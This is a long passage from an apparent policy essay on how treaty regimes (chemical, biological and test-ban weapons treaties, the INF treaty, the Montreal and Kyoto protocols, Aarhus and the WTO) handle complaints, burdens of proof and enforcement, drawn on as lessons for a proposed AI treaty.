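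Russia filed its complaint on 24 October with a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members. The commission would have had 28 days to investigate. Its results would have gone to the convention's review conference that winter (United Nations, 2022). The Council voted on 2 November, with Russia and China in favour, the United States, Britain and France against, and ten members abstaining (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, 2022). The three countries that voted against all have a veto, but the draft was seven votes short of passing in any case.

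Several members said they abstained because evidence was lacking. Mexico's delegate did not object to the Council taking up such a complaint, but thought Russia had not met Article VI's condition of credible evidence. He also objected that Russia would sit on a commission meant to be impartial. Norway's delegate, who had reviewed Russia's documents, found mainly assertions and concluded that Russia had not shown "probable cause" for an investigation. That standard is lower than "all possible evidence" and probably more sensible for deciding whether to start an inquiry. India's delegate called for a binding protocol with a way to verify compliance.

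With the same votes, Russia's commission would have gone ahead under a blocking vote, since only three members voted against it. Some of the ten members that abstained would presumably have voted no if abstaining had let it through, because they considered the accusations baseless. Under a blocking vote, members must openly reject a bad complaint to stop it, which small states may not want to do when a large state brings the complaint.

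Lawyers have also looked to Article 27 of the UN Charter for a way around the veto. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully, but members have rarely followed this rule since the Council's early years. If they had followed it in 2022, Russia and the United States would both have abstained, but France and Britain could still have vetoed the investigation.

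### Chemical weapons: an inspection unless the council stops it

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was signed in 1993 and took effect in 1997, lets any party request an inspection of any place on another party's territory or under its control. The request must include the information that raised the concern, but the requesting state doesn't have to prove a breach. These are called challenge inspections, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes them among its ways of finding hidden AI chips.

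The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council, a group of 41 parties, and to the Director-General of the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required details and starts preparing a team. The accused state may learn of the request only 12 hours before the inspectors land.

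The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. No state has a veto, and the inspection goes ahead if eleven members abstain, stay away or support it.

Once the inspectors arrive, the accused state has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by offering another way to establish the facts instead of full access. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation the state gave, but Article IX does not tell the Council to presume a breach if the state cooperates badly. Paragraph 19 of the nuclear template is harder on the accused, because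 refusing inspectors access can be enough for a report to the Security Council.

The convention deals with false accusations after the inspection, when the Executive Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and, if so, considers making that state pay some of the cost.

### Why governments have not asked

From 1997 to at least 2025, no party requested a challenge inspection, although governments often suspected violations. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at its Guantánamo Bay base, and the United States made accusations of its own. Some officials and analysts warned that the procedure would lose credibility if nobody used it soon.

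On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed civilians in Douma, a Syrian town near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), they should have requested an inspection instead, and the choice of one target was questionable. An inspection would have been lawful and could have produced evidence that other states accepted. But it would have needed the cooperation of Syrian and Russian forces, who controlled the town. OPCW experts who travelled to Syria that month under a separate arrangement reached the site only two weeks after the attack.

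States that accused Russia of using chemical weapons have also relied on steps milder than a challenge inspection. After a nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to test samples on its own territory. In 2021, 45 parties asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny through an Article IX request for clarification, which a state must answer within ten days. Russia denied responsibility and replied with questions of its own. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. OPCW laboratories later found a riot-control agent, which the convention bans in warfare, in samples from a Ukrainian trench. In the year after the American accusation, neither the United States nor Ukraine requested a challenge inspection of a Russian site.

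The voting rule cannot explain this record, because no request has ever reached the Council. Governments have rarely given their reasons, but several are plausible. An inspection that finds nothing helps the accused state and embarrasses the accuser. A detailed request may reveal what an intelligence service knows and how it found out. The accused state can also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser, which few governments with large chemical industries or military laboratories would welcome.

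The timetable also gives a violator some time to hide evidence. The inspected state can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the team enters the country, although it must record the vehicles that leave in the meantime, and the inspection may last no more than 84 hours. On a battlefield, the chemical may have dispersed before inspectors reach the site. Governments also have easier options that avoid a confrontation at a foreign border, such as asking for clarification or inviting experts to their own territory.

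Syria's record is evidence against supporters' argument that challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention deter cheating even if nobody requests one, though deterrence is hard to test. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks, including the one on Douma. Accusations against Russia did contribute to its failure to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. That vote was by secret ballot, so other parties could act against Russia without filing a complaint.

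### The test ban: thirty votes out of fifty-one

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (1996) bans all nuclear explosions and gives a complainant better evidence than the other weapons treaties do. Its International Monitoring System monitors for explosions with seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound stations, and other stations sample the air for radioactive particles. Every party can see the data, so a state without spy satellites can still support a request for an inspection. A state may also use its own technical intelligence to support a request. The network already operates and recorded all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

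Any party can request an on-site inspection. The accused state then has 72 hours to explain the event, and the treaty's Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. Negotiators settled on that number, halfway between the simple majority of 26 in an earlier draft and the two-thirds majority of 34 that China wanted.

The same vote could lead to an inspection under the chemical convention but not under the test ban treaty. This would happen, for example, if 20 members of each council supported the inspection, ten opposed it and the rest abstained.

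The test ban treaty makes an inspection hard to start, but also hard for opponents to stop once it is approved. The inspectors must report on their progress within 25 days of approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. Drilling, or an extension beyond the normal 60 days, needs 26 votes in favor. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of the members object.

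As under the chemical convention, the accused state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. A complainant that makes a frivolous request can face heavier penalties than under that convention. The Council may make it pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

None of this has operated, because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. One of them, Iran, signed in 1996 but has not ratified, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the number of missing ratifications to nine.

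| Procedure | Who can start a case | Who must show what | If too few members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, paragraph 19 | IAEA inspectors, through the Director General | The state must remove a specific doubt | The Board makes no report |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VI | Any party | The complainant must bring evidence of a breach before any investigation | There is no investigation |
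| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | Any party | The complainant gives grounds for concern, and the accused must try to demonstrate compliance | The inspection goes ahead |
| Test ban treaty (not in force) | Any party | The complainant gives technical data, and the accused must try to demonstrate compliance | No inspection starts, but one under way continues |

Only the nuclear system can open a case without one government accusing another, and it has produced at least six findings of non-compliance. Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention both depend on a state coming forward, and up to 2025 they had produced one formal case, brought by a state at war. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the IAEA inspects nuclear sites regularly and so has many more chances to notice something unusual. But the OPCW also inspects chemical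 plants routinely, and no government has requested an inspection under Article IX, even though the voting rule favours the state making the request.

### Two governments and no judge

From 1972, arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union set up joint commissions, in which officials from both sides met in private to raise suspicions and settle technical questions. Neither side could outvote the other, so a commission could reach a decision only if the accused side agreed. The two countries never let a council vote on their arms agreements.

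This worked best when both governments wanted to keep a treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its terms allowed each side to inspect the other's sites only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could not fly more than 480 kilometres and made its own accusations about American launchers in Europe.

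The evidence came from flight tests that only the two governments had tracked. In 2018 American intelligence officials said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. The treaty allowed some long tests from fixed launchers for missiles that would not be based on land, so the accusation depended on showing that both series used the same missile. The joint commission discussed the matter in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister near Moscow. American officials did not attend, because looking at the canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

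The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had no rule on who lost if the evidence stayed inconclusive, so each government decided for itself. Trust & Verify (2018), the bulletin of the London research group VERTIC, recorded that the American Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days from 4 December 2018 to return to full and verifiable compliance. Otherwise the United States would give formal notice of withdrawal. For withdrawal, the treaty required six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that had jeopardised the withdrawing country's supreme interests. Russia kept the disputed missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the treaty had banned.

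## 1987 to 2026: environmental treaties use committees and admit complaints from the public

In 1987, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, were ordinary goods that factories made openly for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A treaty on them therefore had little need for the surprise inspections that weapons negotiators were discussing. Lawsuits were also a poor way to enforce it. CFCs can stay in the air for decades and they spread around the globe, so the extra ultraviolet light that reaches Chile or Australia results from emissions by dozens of countries over many years, and no state could trace its skin cancers to one polluter.

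Many governments were also likely to break the rules because they lacked the means to follow them. A ministry with two officials and no customs records cannot report how much CFC its importers bought, and a court judgment against it would not change that. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, adds that collective obligations fit poorly into a procedure designed for two opposing sides, and that only powerful states can enforce a treaty alone. The newer environmental treaties all had clauses on settling disputes, but by 1996 nobody had used them, although breaches were common.

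The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on these chemicals, got a different kind of procedure almost by accident. Late in the negotiations, the United States proposed an elaborate system for dealing with breaches. Some European delegates suspected a tactic to clutter the agenda, and the negotiators agreed on a short article that postponed the matter. A group of legal experts under Patrick Széll then worked out the details. According to Victor, most governments took little part, which probably helped. A few, led by Norway, wanted something tougher than the interim rules of 1990, and the parties adopted a fuller version in 1992.

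### How a Montreal case runs

The rules now in force are in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Annex II* (1998). A case can start in three ways. One or more parties can write to the treaty's secretariat about another party's conduct, with supporting information. The secretariat can raise a possible breach it notices while preparing its report to the parties. Or a party can report itself if it concludes that it cannot fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

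When one party accuses another, the accused party has three months to reply, or longer if the case requires it. The secretariat must send the papers to the Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint. This committee of ten parties reviews compliance and normally meets twice a year. If the secretariat raised the matter, it first tries to settle it through letters and diplomatic contacts, and involves the committee only if that fails.

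The committee then establishes the facts and causes "as best it can" and looks for an amicable solution. The procedure sets no burden of proof and does not require anyone to show harm. The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. A party involved in a case may not help write the recommendations on it, even if it sits on the committee. The recommendations go to a meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do.

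The parties adopted the procedure in UNEP's *Decision IV/5*, along with a list of possible responses. The list begins with help, such as training, technology and money for collecting data, followed by formal cautions. The last response is to suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade in the chemicals and to receive the treaty's funds. Suspension can hurt a country because the Protocol restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

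In its first five years the committee received no formal complaints and worked mostly on missing data. It invited 16 governments that had persistently failed to report to come and explain themselves. Four did not cooperate. Victor found that half of the others brought some of the data or sent it shortly before the meeting. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to comply, also financed projects to gather the data, and Victor thinks this money mattered more than the questioning. The parties threatened to withdraw the money only once, from Mauritania, and got a result almost immediately.

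The first formal cases came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine reported that they were about to miss their deadlines. Their economies had collapsed when communism ended, and Belarus, Russia and Ukraine needed costly projects to stop using the chemicals. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, agreed to pay for these projects only if the committee approved each country's plan. Russia closed its last CFC factories around the end of 2000.

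By then self-reporting was the main source of formal cases. The secretariat was very reluctant to use its own power to start one, presumably because it depends on the governments it would be accusing. The committee still spends much of its time on overdue paperwork. According to UNEP, the agenda of its 76th meeting included a party that had gone almost five years without telling the secretariat whether it had set up a licensing system for its trade in the chemicals.

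### Do governments fail or cheat?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, considered such cases typical. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that most states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. Governments usually negotiate terms that suit them, and reconsidering each day whether to obey would take more effort than obeying. The Chayeses thought that states usually break treaties because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or staff, or change takes longer than the negotiators expected. Sanctions solve none of these problems, they are expensive, and usually only strong states can impose them on weak ones. The Chayeses instead favored treaties that rely on reporting, discussion and help with compliance. Scholars call this view the management school.

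The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved little, because many treaties require states to do roughly what they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it changes what states would otherwise do. In a deeper treaty, a party gains more by cheating while the others comply, so a larger punishment is needed to deter it. If a government would gain $10 million from a breach and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, it loses on average only if the penalty exceeds $40 million. On this view, which scholars call the enforcement school, good compliance without penalties may only mean that the negotiators avoided hard commitments.

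The early Montreal record partly supports both theories. Five governments admitted their own failures and accepted help, as the Chayeses would expect. But the money came with conditions, and Mauritania complied after a threat. Victor found that the committee had direct influence only where governments could fix the problem fairly easily, as Downs and his colleagues would expect of a body without penalties. He also noticed a pattern that fits neither theory well. Governments that doubted they could meet the Protocol's strict limits resisted a stronger procedure, so the strict limits made penalties harder to negotiate as well as more necessary.

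### CFC-11 from eastern China

The hardest test of the Montreal procedure involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The Protocol had banned its production worldwide from 2010, apart from minor exemptions, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of the gas in the air had fallen only half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that this probably meant new production somewhere in eastern Asia.

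That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, reported that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to show that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The readings could not show where the rest came from, because large parts of the world were too far from the stations to be measured.

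No party filed a complaint against China. The governments discussed the emissions at their meetings in 2018 and 2019 and asked the treaty's scientific and technical panels for reports. A complainant would have had some difficulty proving a breach from high readings alone, because the Protocol limits what a country produces and consumes, while old foam and refrigerators lawfully leak CFC-11 for decades. By 2019 scientists had largely resolved this difficulty, but still no government filed a complaint. Discussion without a formal accusation may have been enough, since China disputed the scale of the illegal production but did not deny that it had taken place.

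Chinese officials inspected foam makers across the country, closed illegal workshops and tightened the rules, and in 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent the head of one company to prison. In 2021 two further studies in *Nature* found that by 2019 emissions from eastern China and worldwide had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012 levels. The timing strongly suggests that Chinese enforcement ended the illegal production, and foreign pressure probably prompted that enforcement. The Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to shut its CFC factories, so the donors had good reason to ask what had happened.

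The management school can fairly cite this case as support, because publicity, questions and a government's own police ended the breach without any penalty under the treaty. The Chinese state had failed to supervise thousands of small firms, but the firms were cheating for money and stopped when they faced closure and prosecution. Detection also depended on the gas drifting across borders to foreign instruments, whereas a secret AI training run gives a neighbouring country nothing to sample.

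### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 placed heavier obligations on its members. Industrial countries accepted caps on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, and meeting them could cost billions. In 2001 negotiators agreed on a compliance committee with two branches. The facilitative branch gave advice, and the enforcement branch, which had ten members, applied penalties that the rules fixed in advance.

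No government had to accuse another, because teams of experts checked each industrial country's emissions figures and accounts every year. If a country did not correct a problem with a mandatory requirement, the team listed it as a "question of implementation", which went to the committee. Where data were missing, the reviewers could insert their own estimate, which the rules required to be conservative so that it did not favour the country. A gap in the records therefore counted against the government that should have kept them, much as an unresolved doubt counts against a state under nuclear safeguards.

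Letting expert reviewers raise cases worked for problems with emissions accounting under the Kyoto Protocol. In the first commitment period, reviewers' questions brought eight countries before the protocol's enforcement branch. In April 2008 the branch suspended Greece from international emissions trading because its system for estimating emissions was inadequate. Greece fixed the system and regained its trading rights that November.

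States tried once to use their own right to complain. In May 2006 South Africa, as chair of the developing countries' group, wrote to the committee about fifteen industrial countries that had not filed a report due that January. Anyone could check that the reports were missing, but the members of the facilitative branch disagreed on whether a letter from one state on behalf of a group counted as a complaint by a party. They dropped the cases of Latvia and Slovenia. For the other thirteen, neither a proposal to proceed nor one to stop won the required three-quarters majority, so the branch took no action. A rule that expressly allowed group complaints would have avoided the argument.

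A country that exceeded its cap would lose the excess plus 30 percent from its allowance for the next period, so a country 10 million tonnes over would lose 13 million. It would also have to write a plan for catching up and could not sell allowances in the meantime. The committee could not apply these penalties until the accounts for 2012 closed in 2015. A country could escape the deduction by refusing another cap.

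Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to emit 6 percent less than in 1990, but by 2009 it was emitting about 17 percent more. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and Canada gave notice that it would leave. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended, and the enforcement branch never considered Canada's excess emissions. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but declined a cap for the second period, so a deduction from their second-period allowances would not have affected them either.

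Canada is the best evidence for the argument of Downs and his colleagues. Its cap was a clear number and it was rich enough to buy allowances, so neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains the breach. Canada stood to lose less by breaking its promise than by keeping it. A larger penalty might not have helped, however, because Canada could leave on a year's notice. The United States had signed the treaty and then refused to ratify it, and heavier penalties would hardly have persuaded it to join. A commitment this costly also needs a heavy penalty for leaving, and Kyoto had none.

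### Paris and missing paperwork

Governments drew the opposite conclusion from Kyoto. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own climate target but does not have to reach it. Article 15 sets up a committee of twelve experts who must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

A party can refer itself to this committee but cannot complain about another party. The committee starts a case on its own only when a required document or step is missing, such as a national climate plan, the regular progress report, or a rich country's forecast of the money it will give to poorer ones. It may take up significant and persistent inconsistencies in a report only with the consent of the government that wrote it. It cannot examine whether a target is ambitious enough or whether the country has met it. It can talk to the government, help it look for funding, recommend a plan,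 or publish a finding that a document is missing.

The committee had many possible cases in 2025. New national plans were due on 10 February, and only 13 of 195 parties met the deadline. When the UN climate secretariat reviewed the plans that autumn, it had new ones from 64 parties. A government with an older plan still on the UN register could argue that it already had a plan. The committee can do nothing about a government that leaves. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and ceased to be a party in January 2026.

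A missing document is easy to prove because a public register shows which governments have filed. The committee can act only on missing documents, not on a weak plan that a government files on time. Small island states that wanted a ruling on whether large emitters were breaking the law turned to the International Court of Justice.

### The Aarhus Convention: complaints from anyone

Under the ozone and climate treaties, only governments, reviewers and officials can start a case. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 covers how governments treat people. It gives the public rights to see environmental information, take part in decisions on projects such as power stations, and go to court over the environment at an affordable cost. It has 48 parties, most in Europe and Central Asia. When a British court charges a campaigner too much, no other state is harmed, so a system that relied on complaints by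 states would almost never be used.

Since 2002 a compliance committee has therefore accepted complaints from members of the public, including campaign groups. Complainants must provide supporting information, but they need not have suffered harm or be citizens of the country concerned. The committee can reject complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and it considers whether the complainant could have used the national courts first. States can also complain about each other or refer themselves. The convention's special rapporteur, who protects environmental campaigners from harassment, recently made his first referral to the committee.

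Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges* shows that complaints from the public had been numbered up to 233 by July 2026. One of the latest came from an individual who complained that a Scottish council had heard only two of 860 objectors before approving an electricity substation. The government replied that the complainant should have gone to court first. Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* (2026) reports that about 35 percent of public complaints have been found inadmissible or have ended without findings. Landmark Chambers is a group of London barristers, some of whom have represented the government before the committee.

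*Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the findings that added something new to the law. More than ninety began with a complaint from the public and two with a complaint from a state, one against Ukraine and one against Belarus. Committee members are unpaid, and complaints can take years. Jonas Ebbesson, who chaired the committee for ten years, says it has promoted compliance and has more weight than he expected in 1998, but his main concern in *Ten years a chair* (2025) is that it has too many cases and too little money to review them promptly.

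The committee's findings are not directly binding. Every four years, a meeting of all the parties decides whether to endorse them. Endorsement makes a finding part of the agreed reading of the treaty, which courts and governments should then take into account. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg credit the committee's patient exchanges with some real changes, including the European Union's 2021 reform of the rules on who may challenge its environmental decisions. If a country still does not comply, the parties can issue a caution. Bulgaria has had one since 2017 because it does not accept that it must let the public challenge certain plans and permits, a dispute that more training or funding would not resolve. The draft decision for 2025, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Position Paper of the EU and its Member States* (2025), kept that caution and threatened another from January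 2028.

### Britain refuses a finding

In 2017 the campaign group Friends of the Earth complained that Britain had not consulted the public on the bill that took European law into British law after Brexit. The committee took until October 2025 to find a breach. Parallel Parliament's *Aarhus Convention* (2025) reproduces a written answer in which the minister told Parliament that the government "strongly" disagreed with the committee's interpretation. The government's objection had some substance, because the finding would require governments to consult on draft laws and came only weeks before the parties were due to endorse it.

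The meeting opened in Geneva on 17 November. Barritt and Day report in *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice* that, on the first morning, the government said it would also refuse a much older set of findings on the cost of going to court. It proposed that the parties postpone all findings against all countries until their next regular meeting in 2029. The EU also wanted to postpone the latest findings. Its draft position paper would have required nine or twelve months' notice before findings could be endorsed, with immediate effect.

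The committee's chair, Áine Ryall, told the delegates, "We have played by your rules." Eleanor Sharpston, a committee member and former senior lawyer at the EU's highest court, accepted that the parties could change the procedure, but said that normally "you change the rules for the future, you do not retrofit them". Her objection seems right. A longer deadline for later meetings would be sensible, because six weeks is a short time to study a finding that took eight years. But applying it at once would have helped the governments that the findings criticised.

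The EU then gave way, but Britain did not. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records that the parties agreed by consensus to postpone only the decision on Britain. They could have tried to outvote Britain, since the rules allow a decision by three quarters of the votes if consensus fails, but they chose not to. The parties had held only two formal votes in the convention's history, the second at this same meeting, when they re-elected the special rapporteur by 41 votes to 1. A vote against the EU would be hopeless, since its 27 member states are more than half of the parties.

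Before Britain refused, the EU rejected findings against itself in 2017 and 2021, and the parties postponed their decisions on those findings. Schneider and Andrusevych list the British case as the only finding that still lacks endorsement, so the EU's refusals delayed endorsement but did not prevent it. Britain's refusal may have the same effect.

A decision on the postponed findings may have to wait until 2029. The EU had suggested an extraordinary meeting in 2026 to consider them, but the secretariat warned that it might not be able to pay for one, with only about $20,000 available for the year. The Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026) contains the EU's statements in Geneva that June. They deal with a survey of governments' experiences with the committee and do not mention an extraordinary meeting. The EU also backed a British suggestion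 that the parties might reopen the 2002 decision that set up the committee.

In April 2026 the committee asked Britain for a plan to correct its breaches. Britain answered in June that providing one would not be appropriate, because the postponement meant the parties had not endorsed the decision. The parties did endorse the earlier findings on costs. No5 (2026), another group of barristers, notes that they recorded in both 2017 and 2021 that Britain's rules on who pays in certain environmental cases were unfair and too expensive, and those two decisions still stand. Britain has known for eight years what the parties expect and can afford to do it, so its case does not fit the Chayeses' explanation of why states fail to comply.

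A person who loses an environmental case in England normally pays no more than £5,000 of the other side's costs, and an organisation no more than £10,000. UA.News' *UK considers limiting protection for environmental lawsuits*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, says the Ministry of Justice held closed meetings on removing those limits or raising them at each stage of an appeal. A spokesperson said that Britain complies with the convention and does not plan to remove the protection for well-founded claims.

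## 1995 to 2026: who uses the World Trade Organization's court

Britain could hold up a finding against itself in 2025 because the parties to the Aarhus Convention preferred to decide by consensus. Governments that lost trade cases under the GATT could do the same, because members adopted a panel's report only if everyone agreed, including the loser (Switzer, *The World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement Mechanism*). The 1985 report on European canned fruit, for example, never took effect.

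When the WTO opened in 1995, governments kept the consensus rule but reversed its effect. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, must set up a panel by the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda, unless the members, including the complainant, decide by consensus not to. Consensus is also needed to stop the Body from adopting a panel's report, adopting a ruling on appeal or authorising retaliation. By February 2021 members had brought almost 600 disputes, which had produced over 350 rulings.

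The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding also sets deadlines. The two governments must first talk for up to 60 days. A case should then take no more than a year from the creation of the panel to a final ruling, including an appeal, and the loser normally gets at most 15 months to comply. If it doesn't, the winner can ask to retaliate, and arbitration over the amount should take another 60 days. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, a complainant may wait more than two and a half years to retaliate.

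Retaliation also covers only the damage that continues after the losing member's deadline to comply. A member can therefore break a rule for two years, stop before the deadline and face no retaliation. This remedy works much better against tariffs and quotas, which governments tend to keep for years, than against a breach that lasts three weeks.

### How proof passes between the sides

In 1995 the United States limited imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India. A transitional agreement on textiles allowed such limits if imports were seriously damaging a domestic industry. India won before the panel but appealed over the burden of proof, an issue that would matter in later disputes. India argued that a government relying on an exception must prove that it meets the conditions. The United States answered that the agreement gave it a right to impose limits, so India had to prove that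 the United States had misused that right.

The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1997 that India had to present its evidence first, because no court could work if merely making a claim counted as proof. The party that asserts something must bring enough evidence to raise a presumption that it is true. The burden then shifts to the other party, which loses unless it brings enough evidence to rebut the presumption. The Appellate Body did not say how much evidence is enough, because the amount varies with the rule and the case.

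It also treated the power to limit textile imports as part of the basic bargain, not as an exception. If the negotiators had written it as an exception to a general ban, the United States would have had to prove that it met the conditions. Treaty drafters can therefore shift the burden of proof by how they structure a clause, without mentioning proof.

The ruling left some confusion about whether the whole burden of proof shifts to the respondent or only a duty to answer. Suppose a complainant's evidence makes a breach 60 percent likely and the respondent's answer lowers this to exactly 50 percent. The respondent loses if the whole burden has shifted, because it has not disproved the breach, but the complainant loses if the respondent only had to answer, because the breach has not been proved. *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption into WTO Dispute Settlement* (Barcelo 2008) calls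 the Appellate Body's terms "disturbingly ambiguous" and warns that a future panel might take a prima facie case to require an overwhelming level of proof.

A WTO panel has no inspectors and cannot enter a building. This matters less in most trade disputes, because the measure is a published law and the two sides argue about its meaning. Sometimes, though, the respondent holds the facts the panel needs. A panel may ask any person or body for information, and a member "should respond promptly and fully". In a 1999 dispute between Brazil and Canada over aircraft financing, the Appellate Body held that members have a duty to respond and that a panel may draw conclusions against a member that refuses.

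### The United States sues over bananas

In the 1990s the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, admitted about 2.5 million tonnes of bananas a year at a low duty and charged a very high duty on the rest. Bananas from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific entered duty-free. Importers needed licences to use the low duty, and the EC allocated them in a way that disadvantaged American traders such as Chiquita and Dole. Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States filed a joint complaint in 1996.

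The EC objected that the United States had never exported bananas to Europe and so had no right to bring a case about trade in bananas. It argued that international law requires a complainant to have a legal interest, and cited judgments of the International Court of Justice. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected the objection in 1997. It found no general rule in those judgments that every international complainant needs a legal interest, so whether one was required depended on the treaty.

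Under the WTO's rules, a member needs a "substantial trade interest" to join other members' consultations and a "substantial interest" to take part in a case as a third party. The rules set no such condition for complainants, and the Appellate Body refused to infer one. It relied on the opening words of Article XXIII of the GATT, "If any Member should consider", and on a clause requiring each member to judge for itself whether a case would be "fruitful". It concluded that a member has broad discretion and is "largely self-regulating" in deciding whether to sue.

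Although it did not need to, the Appellate Body also explained why the United States had a stake in the case. The country grew some bananas and might export them one day. European rules could affect world supplies and prices, and so the American market. Because economies had become more interdependent, members had a greater interest than before in seeing others obey the rules. Finally, nobody disputed that the United States could sue over trade in services, and those claims were closely tied to its claims about goods. The Appellate Body added that none of these factors would necessarily settle another case.

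This leaves some doubt about whether a member with no connection to a market may bring a case, but the doubt has mattered little in practice. In a 2001 dispute over corn syrup, the Appellate Body held that panels must presume that a member requesting a panel has used its judgement in good faith, so a respondent has almost no grounds to contest that member's right to bring the case.

The EC also argued that the missing exports rebutted the presumption of harm. The panel had rejected this argument with little more than a footnote, as the Appellate Body noted, but the Appellate Body upheld the finding as far as it concerned American trade in goods. It also relied on the facts that gave the United States standing and on the 1987 ruling on American petroleum taxes.

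### What a breach costs

Harm matters again when the winner of a case asks to retaliate, because Article 22.4 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding caps retaliation at the winner's loss. If arbitrators set the amount, nobody can appeal their figure.

In January 1999 the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year. The original three-member panel, acting as arbitrator, rejected that figure and set the level at $191.4 million (WTO, *European Communities*, 1999). The European Commission's case summary, *WT/DS27*, dates the authorisation to retaliate to 19 April 1999, three years after the request for a panel.

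None of the award was based on the facts that had given the United States standing over goods. The arbitrators counted only the business American firms had lost distributing bananas in Europe and the profits they would have made with more licences. They refused to count American goods, such as fertiliser, that growers in Latin America would have bought, because Ecuador or another growing country could have claimed for the same lost bananas and the EC would then have paid twice.

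The WTO's *European Communities* (2017) records that Ecuador asked for $450 million in November 1999. The arbitrators allowed $201.6 million. They assumed that without the breach Ecuador's banana sales to Europe would have returned to their best level of the past decade, and that Ecuadorian firms would have distributed 60 percent of those bananas.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American laws shut out its online betting companies, and won. It then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year, more than twice the size of its economy. The United States put the loss at no more than $500,000. In 2007 the arbitrators set it at $21 million. Their figure was lower than Antigua's mostly because Antigua assumed that the United States would have complied by opening its whole market to online gambling, while the majority of the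 arbitrators assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races.

| Complainant and dispute | Asked for, per year | Allowed, per year | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, European banana rules (1999) | $520 million | $191.4 million | 37% |
| United States, European ban on hormone-treated beef (1999) | $202 million | $116.8 million | 58% |
| Canada, European ban on hormone-treated beef (1999) | C$75 million | C$11.3 million | 15% |
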